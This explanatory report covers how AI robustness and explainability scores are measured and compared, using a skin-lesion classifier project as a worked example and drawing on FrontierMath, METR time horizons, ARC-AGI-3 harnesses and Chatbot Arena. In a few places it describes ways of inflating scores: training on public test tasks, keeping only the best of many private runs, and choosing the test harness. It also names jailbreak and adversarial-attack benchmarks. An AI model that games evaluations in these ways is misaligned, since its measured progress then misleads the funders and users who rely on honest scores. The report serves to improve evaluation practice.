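FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' rankings stayed similar but all their scores rose.

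Errors in a benchmark's answer key can hold scores down for years. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a perfect model will score about 90%. Correcting the key then makes every model appear to improve. A project that had measured its baseline on the old FrontierMath and its final result on the new one would have reported the correction as progress. To address this, Epoch rescored a selection of notable models on the new version, according to posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

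### A corrected calculation

A change in the analysis can have the same effect even if the test stays the same. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. METR gives a model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

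success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. The mistake had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so the old series exaggerated the growth between them. Suppose a model had a horizon of ten hours before the correction and eight after it. If its successor then had a corrected horizon of ten hours, someone comparing that with the older model's original figure would see no progress, although the horizon had grown by a quarter.

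If a project uses the time horizon as a KPI, fixing its system's careless mistakes could also make the indicator worse. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% further out. When METR's analyst counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for the model Claude Opus 4.6, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

METR also enlarged its task set in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR handles this change well because *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old series next to the new one and lists every addition and correction with its date.

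### A better starting model

Few teams train a model from scratch, so the hospitals would probably start with a base model, a general image model trained by someone else, and continue training it on images of lesions. By month 36 they could have switched to a newer base model that handles phone photographs better for reasons unrelated to their research.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how far safety scores simply follow general ability. They measured ability by combining the results of 12 tests into one score for language models, and by ordinary ImageNet accuracy for image models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability, from 100% for an identical order to −100% for the reverse.

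| Benchmark | Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | A search for small harmful changes to a picture | −41.8% |

All four count as tests of adversarial robustness, but a generally better model will usually score higher on the first two and may score lower on the others. Ren and colleagues think ImageNet-A and ANLI may once have measured something distinct, so a team should check the correlation on current models before relying on these figures.

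They found the same split between two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. If one model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and another always states 95% and is right 95% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second model looks far better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across image models, the Brier score had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 15.2% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare calibration methods on one model.

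Patients don't care whether a robust app owes its robustness to the hospitals or to the base model. The funder does, because it paid for the research. To separate the two, the team can apply the month-1 training method to the new base model and, if it can still run the old one, the new method to that. The accuracies on phone photographs might be:

| | Base model of month 1 | Base model of month 36 |
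|---|---|---|
| Training method of month 1 | 74% | 80% |
| The project's new method | 77% | 82% |

The project has met its target of 82%, but six of the eight points it gained came from the new base model. The new method added two points to the new base model's score and three to the old one's. The team would need a paired comparison and repeated runs to show that these smaller gains were not due to chance.

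### Test data in the training data

A model trained on the test cases can reproduce memorised answers. If the new base model had memorised a tenth of the phone photographs with their diagnoses and still got 74% of the others right, its score would be 0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 74% = 76.6%.

This problem, called contamination, is hard to prove. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from almost 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons changed by 5–10%. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks, one of which the previous model had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. That looks suspicious, but Anthropic, the developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model is also particularly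 good at this type of work. METR's analyst suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Once a benchmark's solutions are public, it may be compromised for every later model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a set of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Epoch lists solutions published by others, partly because they may end up in later models' training data. In October 2026, OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems. A model trained in 2027 could score well on those problems by recalling the published proofs.

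The hospitals can guard against contamination by keeping the 1,000 phone photographs off the internet and never sending them to an outside company whose terms allow training on customers' data. They should also collect new photographs near the end of the project, after the final base model has appeared. If the new version beats the month-1 model by eight points on the old photographs but by only two on the new ones, contamination is one possible reason.

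### A test with no room left

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is better. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to Epoch AI. That tier has 43 problems, so only about five remained for measuring further progress.

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but measuring it requires tasks long enough that the model fails them. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and it has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Above that level, the model may still be improving, but its measured horizon depends mostly on how the analyst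 fits the curve.

A project can prepare for a test becoming too easy by including a harder version from the start. If the lesion classifier gets 97% of slightly blurred photographs right in month 12, the team can follow its accuracy on badly blurred ones, for which it has a baseline from month 1. Tests can also be too hard. If every version of the classifier scores 0% under a strong attack, a weaker attack may reveal progress.

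### Goodhart's law

The argument behind Goodhart's law is that a score depends partly on the property it is named after and partly on other things, such as which cases are in the test. The score may follow the property quite well as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once a grant or a reputation depends on the score, developers look for the easiest way to raise it. If that is to change one of the other things, the score rises without any improvement in the property.

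This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 78%, and keeps the one that does best on 1,000 test photographs. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the chosen version would score about 80.4% on average, only because the team picked the luckiest one. Similar versions make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would recur each time the team used the same photographs to choose.

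*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this worry to time horizons. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on them, perhaps without meaning to. The post makes a good case that this would have been easy, but does not show that anyone did it.

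Goodhart's law is a warning about incentives and doesn't predict whether or how far a score will drift from the property it is meant to measure. Sometimes the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the system. For example, training on blurred photographs to pass a blur test is worthwhile if patients' photographs are blurred in the same way. Dropping the target would not help, because the team could then choose which results to present as success after seeing them.

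The team can also measure this drift by setting its target on one measure and keeping a second measure of the same property that developers never see. If the first rises by eight points and the second by seven, most of the progress is probably real, but if the second rises by only one, the team has mainly learned to score well on the first measure.

### A monitoring schedule for the skin-lesion project

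The hospitals need two sets of phone photographs. Developers can use a working set of 500 as often as they like. A data manager who does not work on the model keeps the 1,000 photographs for the KPI and gives developers only the totals until the project ends.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Month 1 | The team stores the first model in a form it can still run in three years, together with the training code, the app's cropping and compression, and the scoring program. It trains the baseline method five times. |
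| Every month | Developers test the current version on the working set and on artificially blurred clinic photographs. These results guide their work and do not count towards the KPI. |
| Months 12 and 24 | The data manager runs the stored model and the current one on the 1,000 photographs and reports the paired difference. |
| Whenever the base model changes | The team trains the baseline method on the new base model as well. |
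| Whenever the test data, scoring or software changes | The data manager reruns the stored model and the last reported version before anyone publishes a new score. |
| Month 36 | The data manager repeats the paired test, also on 500 fresh photographs from the last six months. The team trains the old and new methods five times each on the final base model. |

The team runs the stored model each time to check the measurement itself. The model got 740 photographs right in month 1 and should get 740 right in month 24. If it gets 752, something in the test has changed, and the team has to find out what before interpreting the new version's score.

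A version log makes that search possible. For every result, it records the date, the person who ran the test, the versions of the model and base model, the training data, the seed, the scoring program and the exact list of test photographs. Anyone who reads the final report should be able to trace each number to one line in the log.

The team publishes every result from months 12, 24 and 36, including any drop in performance. Each time, it reports how many photographs the new version gained (now classified correctly, previously wrong) and how many it lost (the reverse), how many malignant lesions it found, and its accuracy on clinic photographs. A version that gains 70 photographs and loses 40 is better on average, but if most of the 40 are melanomas, the hospitals should not install it.

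Sooner or later an indicator may need replacing, because it is saturated or contaminated or its answer key is wrong. Suppose that in month 24 a laboratory discovers that 60 of the 1,000 diagnoses were wrong. These are the scores before and after the correction:

| | Old answer key | Corrected answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Stored model of month 1 | 74% | 77% |
| Version of month 24 | 79% | 83% |

Without a rule, a laboratory's corrections to the key would make the project appear to have passed its 82% target. The team should agree in month 1 to run the stored model on the corrected key first and set the new target from that result, before anyone sees the current version's score. If the project promised a gain of eight points, the new target is 85%, and the month-24 version has not reached it.

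The team then publishes both series, with a visible break between them and at least two versions scored on both the old and new tests. It should not convert old scores into new ones by adding a fixed number, since the correction raised one model's score by three points and the other's by four. If the old test can still run, the data manager also completes that series in month 36, so that the funder can see the result on the terms it originally agreed to.

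## Comparing results between projects

A team that has stored its first model can rerun it whenever a test changes, but the team can seldom rerun another project's model. Anyone comparing two projects therefore usually has only the published scores and whatever the teams recorded about their tests.

Suppose the hospitals in the invented skin-lesion project report a robust accuracy of 50%, and a second invented project, which is building a mole-checking app, reports 70%. The app looks far more robust, but the two teams tested in different ways:

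| What must match | Skin-lesion classifier | Mole-checking app |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 photographs from two hospitals | 400 photographs from a public collection, without the blurred ones |
| Allowed change | Up to 2/255 per colour value | Up to 1/255 per colour value |
| Attack strength | AutoAttack and a tailored test | One search with 20 steps |
| Metric | Right under attack ÷ all photographs | Right under attack ÷ photographs that were right before the attack |
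| Test harness | Includes the app's cropping and compression | Model only |
| Compute | One calculation per photograph | A vote over ten calculations |
| Model access | Attackers know the whole model | Attackers see only its answers |
| Selection of runs | One model, chosen in advance | The best of eight training runs |

The difference in metric is easy to correct. If the mole-checking app gets 80% of the unaltered photographs right and withstands the attack on 70% of those, then under attack it gets 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of all photographs right. That removes 14 of the 20 points. The published figures are not enough to work out the effect of the other differences. Most of them probably make the mole-checking app look better, but compression may erase some of the attackers' changes, which would improve the hospitals' result.

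Two projects can use the same metric and the same allowed change (robustness "of what" and "to what", in Tamponi and colleagues' terms) and still differ in the other six rows. Naming the attack is not enough to make results comparable either, since AttackBench found that the same attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another.

The best remedy is for each team to run the other's model on its own test:

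| | Hospitals' test | Mole-checking app's test |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion classifier | 50% | 73% |
| Mole-checking app | 38% | 70% |

With these results, the hospitals' classifier is ahead on both tests, although it was 20 points behind in the published scores. If each model had done better on its own test, neither would be better overall, and a buyer would have to decide which test is closer to the intended use.

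This remedy works only for projects with similar tasks. A funder cannot test a phishing detector and a skin-lesion classifier on the same data, and 70% robust accuracy may be excellent for one and useless for the other. Comparing how many of their targets the projects met is no fairer, because each project chose its own targets. When the tasks differ, the funder can reasonably compare only how well each project supported its claims.

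### One model, two scores on the same day

The test harness is the software, prompts, tools and settings that testers use to run a benchmark, and it can greatly affect the score. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's makers published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. On the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and has to decide for itself what to write in its notes for later. On the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them:

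| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are the best results on each harness, and they come from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. The scores on the two harnesses differed by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points on the Standard harness but only about three on the Provider Adapter harness, where runs also cost less at every effort level. Knowing the model, the benchmark and the date is therefore not enough to predict the score.

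Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

OpenAI had already tested Sol with its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and the software condensed the conversation. Astra's 99.9% comes from a different, semi-private set of games, so comparing it with 38.3% is not fair either.

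OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings that customers use. It benefits from the higher scores, but the argument is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a product will perform. ARC Prize prefers the neutral harness for comparing models from different companies, and now publishes both results, clearly labelled. A project could do the same. The hospitals could test the whole app to learn what patients will experience, and the classifier alone to compare it with other classifiers.

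### Which runs reach the public

Two projects can use the same test and harness but differ in how many attempts they made. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The organisers calculate each model's score from these votes and the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, while the study found no private models from academic laboratories.

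To measure this effect, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. A company that is allowed to withdraw the lower score can therefore keep a higher one that it got by chance.

With more attempts, luck alone could raise the highest score considerably. If 27 identical models each have a margin of error of 21 points, the highest score will on average be about 21 points above the true one (assuming independent, normally distributed errors). Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them may be genuine. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Their simulations are less useful because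 the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Companies with more models on the site also see more of its questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

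Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the rules. Their main proposal, which would also apply to Cohere, is that the organisers permanently publish every submitted score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. The equivalent in a funded project is to report how many models the team trained, how many it tested on the final data and how it chose the one in the report.

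Scores can also change after publication. According to TNW, a journalist at Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Revisions can have innocent reasons, but a project should date and explain each one.

### Adding robustness and explanation together

A composite score is one number made by weighting and adding several indicators. Suppose project A scores 0.90 on robustness and 0.50 on explanation, and project B scores 0.60 and 0.75.

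| Weights (robustness / explanation) | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.70 | 0.675 |
| 40% / 60% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Equal weights put A first, and a slightly higher weight on explanation puts B first. If *w* is the weight on robustness, A leads when:

0.90*w* + 0.50(1 − *w*) > 0.60*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*)

This is true when *w* is above about 0.45, so the winner depends on whether the funder gives robustness 40% or 50% of the weight. The funder cannot derive that weight from the two systems and has to decide what matters more.

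The comparison depends on the indicators' scales as well as their weights. The explanation score might be the share of photographs in which the area marked by the heat map beats a control area. An uninformative map would then score 0.50, so A's score of 0.50 is no better than chance. If the funder rescales this indicator so that chance counts as zero, A's score becomes 0 and B's falls from 0.75 to 0.50. With equal weights, A's combined score is then 0.45 and B's is 0.55. Multiplying the original scores instead of adding them gives both projects 0.45.

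A's original lead of 0.025 may also be due to chance. If each of the four scores is a proportion of 1,000 independent cases, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.027.

There is still a decent case for composite scores. A funder with 131 proposals and money for three has to weigh different qualities against each other, and published weights are easier to challenge than reviewers' private impressions. A single number is also easier to follow over several years and to explain to a minister.

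One proposal is the SAFE metrics, named after sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability. Sustainability here means robustness to unusual or manipulated data. The metrics are listed in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but the OECD does not vet or endorse the entries. The developers argue that no standardised metrics yet provide an overall assessment, and they base all four measures on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. This common basis makes the scales more alike, but it doesn't determine how large a gain in fairness should make up for a given loss of accuracy.

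The alternative is a profile, which keeps the scores separate and sets a minimum for each. With minimums of 0.70 for robustness and 0.60 for explanation, A fails on explanation and B fails on robustness. The funder learns that neither project is good enough yet, which neither composite showed. Setting the minimums also involves value judgements, and a project at 0.69 fails while one at 0.70 passes, although the difference may be due to chance. But a high score on one measure can't offset a failure on another, as it could with the averaged A-to-G grades. A funder who still needs a ranking can calculate a composite for the projects that pass, using weights fixed in advance, and publish the range of weights for which the order stays the same.

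### Shared challenges with hidden tests

In a shared challenge, teams submit their systems and the organisers run them on data that no competitor has seen. Every system is tested with the same data, allowed change, metric and harness. The rules still have to limit computing power and the number of attempts.

The Commission asked for at least three challenges of this kind in call HORIZON-CL4-2023-HUMAN-01-04, listed on CORDIS as *Open innovation*. ETP-Logistics's copy of the call includes explainability and robustness among the challenge topics. Projects from the 2024 call have to join these challenges.

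The resulting project, AI-BOOST, began in September 2023 and planned seven challenges. The first and largest was for developers of large language models. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, 94 applicants completed the process, and four winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time. According to CORDIS's announcement of the winners, they then had to build a model with at least 30 billion parameters. In February 2026, the EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC JU (2026), announced another AI-BOOST challenge to choose a single proposal for training a frontier model.

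Four smaller challenges followed in summer 2026, on generative AI for agriculture, industrial engineering, healthcare and autonomous mobility. Zabala Innovation, which coordinates AI-BOOST, advertised up to €28,500 in the first phase and a final prize of €100,000. The healthcare challenge is about improving clinical datasets, according to the European Commission's *AI-BOOST and EUCAIM launch a Generative AI Challenge for Healthcare* (2026).

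Judging by their descriptions, none of these six challenges is mainly about robustness or explainability. AI-BOOST may have run or planned a less publicized one that is, but a consortium should not rely on it as its only comparison with other projects.

HYPERVIEW2, which the European Space Agency (ESA) hosts outside the programme, is a closer match. Participants build explainable models that use aerial and satellite images to estimate the amounts of six elements, such as copper and zinc, in soil. The organisers assess the quality of the estimates and the models' robustness, which they investigate with explanation techniques. This robustness test depends on the explanations being faithful, so it would be useful to also measure accuracy on images from new regions.

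### Re-testing by one organisation

Projects can also keep their own tests and let one organisation re-test the finished systems, as RobustBench and ARC Prize do. The organisation needs access to the systems and enough money, since some of ARC Prize's runs with Astra cost almost $50,000. For medical projects it would also need to test on patients' data, although it could send its test software to the hospital and collect only the results.

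A central tester can still treat projects unequally. Chatbot Arena collected all the votes and calculated all the scores itself, but its rules on private model versions and data led to unequal treatment. A funder who pays for re-testing should therefore publish the rules, including the number of attempts allowed, and apply them to every project.

### The AI Act and its missing standards

Article 15 of the AI Act sets the robustness requirement for high-risk systems, and its second paragraph concerns measurement. As Tamponi and colleagues read it, the lawmakers acknowledge that benchmarks and measurement methods are lacking and expect the Commission to work with others to develop them. The Act doesn't specify what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should create and maintain it, so an applicant can't cite Article 15(2) to justify choosing a particular test.

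The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Developers don't have to follow them, but those who do are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards were due in April 2025 and are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, mentions the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A three-year project that began in 2025 may finish before its system has to comply.

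The draft standard most relevant to robustness has been prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In May 2025, Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the website of the German standards institute. The plan has since changed:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Draft sent to national members for comment in May 2026 |
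| 2 | Transparency | DIN dates its draft January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | In development in July 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Opened on 4 August 2026 |

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the first three subjects, and the start of Part 4 comes from DIN. DIN still titles Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" but now summarizes it as a document on transparency. Robustness appears in none of the new titles, and it is unclear which part will cover it. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will apply to all sectors, so it is unlikely to contain a threshold for skin-lesion apps.

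To publish AI standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards bodies, decided to let drafts skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. They will address any comments in the next version. A first edition may soon be out of date, so a project that cites one should give its year.

International standards are further along but less specific:

- Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks distinguishes statistical methods, which compare performance with and without a disturbance, from mathematical proofs and from experiments with expert judgement. Part 2 covers proofs. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in November 2025, a planned Part 3 was to cover attacks and distribution shift.
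- ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes objectives and approaches for explainability. A team can use it to explain which kind of explanation it offers and why.
- ISO/IEC TR 42106 is an overview of how to benchmark different quality characteristics of AI systems. Portail Qualité listed it as in development in 2023.

A project can take terms and methods from these documents, but "We follow ISO/IEC 24029" is not a KPI, because two teams could follow the series and still choose different disturbances, metrics and targets.

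### Common metrics or sector-specific ones

RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares British and French programmes, says that the lack of agreed definitions makes consistent evaluation harder, but also that generic frameworks are often inadequate for specific uses.

Tamponi and colleagues use two medical image classifiers to show the problem. One detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams reported the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, before and after these changes. If it dropped by 0.05 in both cases, we still couldn't tell which system is more robust, because one drop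 comes from attacks and the other from a change of country.

The Commission's research centre wants a small number of general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, linked to detailed standards for each field, with a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks. Sector standards would take longer to write, and small fields might never get one. But the proposal by Tamponi and colleagues fits the evidence better, because general metrics alone don't make the two classifiers comparable.

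Funders could already require every project to use the same reporting format and include a few common figures, such as accuracy with and without the disturbance. Each field would still choose its own disturbance and minimum level. Scores would then be comparable within a field, and outsiders could see why they are not comparable across fields.

### A one-page reporting table

The following format covers both robustness and explainability, and is filled in with invented results for the skin-lesion project. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry and more useful than a blank. If two projects differ in any row from "Data" to "Selection of runs", readers should not rank them by score without a new test.

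| Item | Robustness to attack | Faithfulness of heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier resists small digital changes | The answer depends more on the marked area than on prominent outlines |
| System and version | Classifier 3.2 | Classifier 3.2 with one named heat-map method |
| Data | 1,000 clinic photographs, 200 malignant, never used in training | 1,000 phone photographs, 200 malignant, never used in training |
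| Allowed change | Up to 2/255 per colour value | Strong blur of a stated width over a tenth of the picture |
| Attack or control | AutoAttack; tailored test by two outsiders, 40 hours each | The tenth marked by an edge detector |
| Metric | Right under every attack ÷ all photographs | Photographs where the marked area causes the larger fall ÷ all photographs |
| Test harness | Software version, settings, cropping and compression | Software version, settings, cropping and compression |
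| Compute | One calculation per photograph; stated number of attack queries | Stated number of calculations per map |
| Model access | Attackers know the whole model | Testers can read the model's probabilities |
| Selection of runs | Five models trained, one chosen on other data, one final test | Three methods tried on other data, one final test |
| Baseline and result | 5% in month 1, 50% in month 36 (± 3.1 points) | 56% in month 1, 70% in month 36 (± 2.8 points) |
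| Side effects | Clinic accuracy 87% before, 86% after | Clinic accuracy 87% before, 86% after |
| Tester | University team; outsiders for the tailored test | Data manager who did not develop the maps |
| Access for outsiders | Code public; model on request; photographs stay at the hospital | Code public; maps on request; photographs stay at the hospital |
| Revisions | Date, old value, new value and reason | Date, old value, new value and reason |
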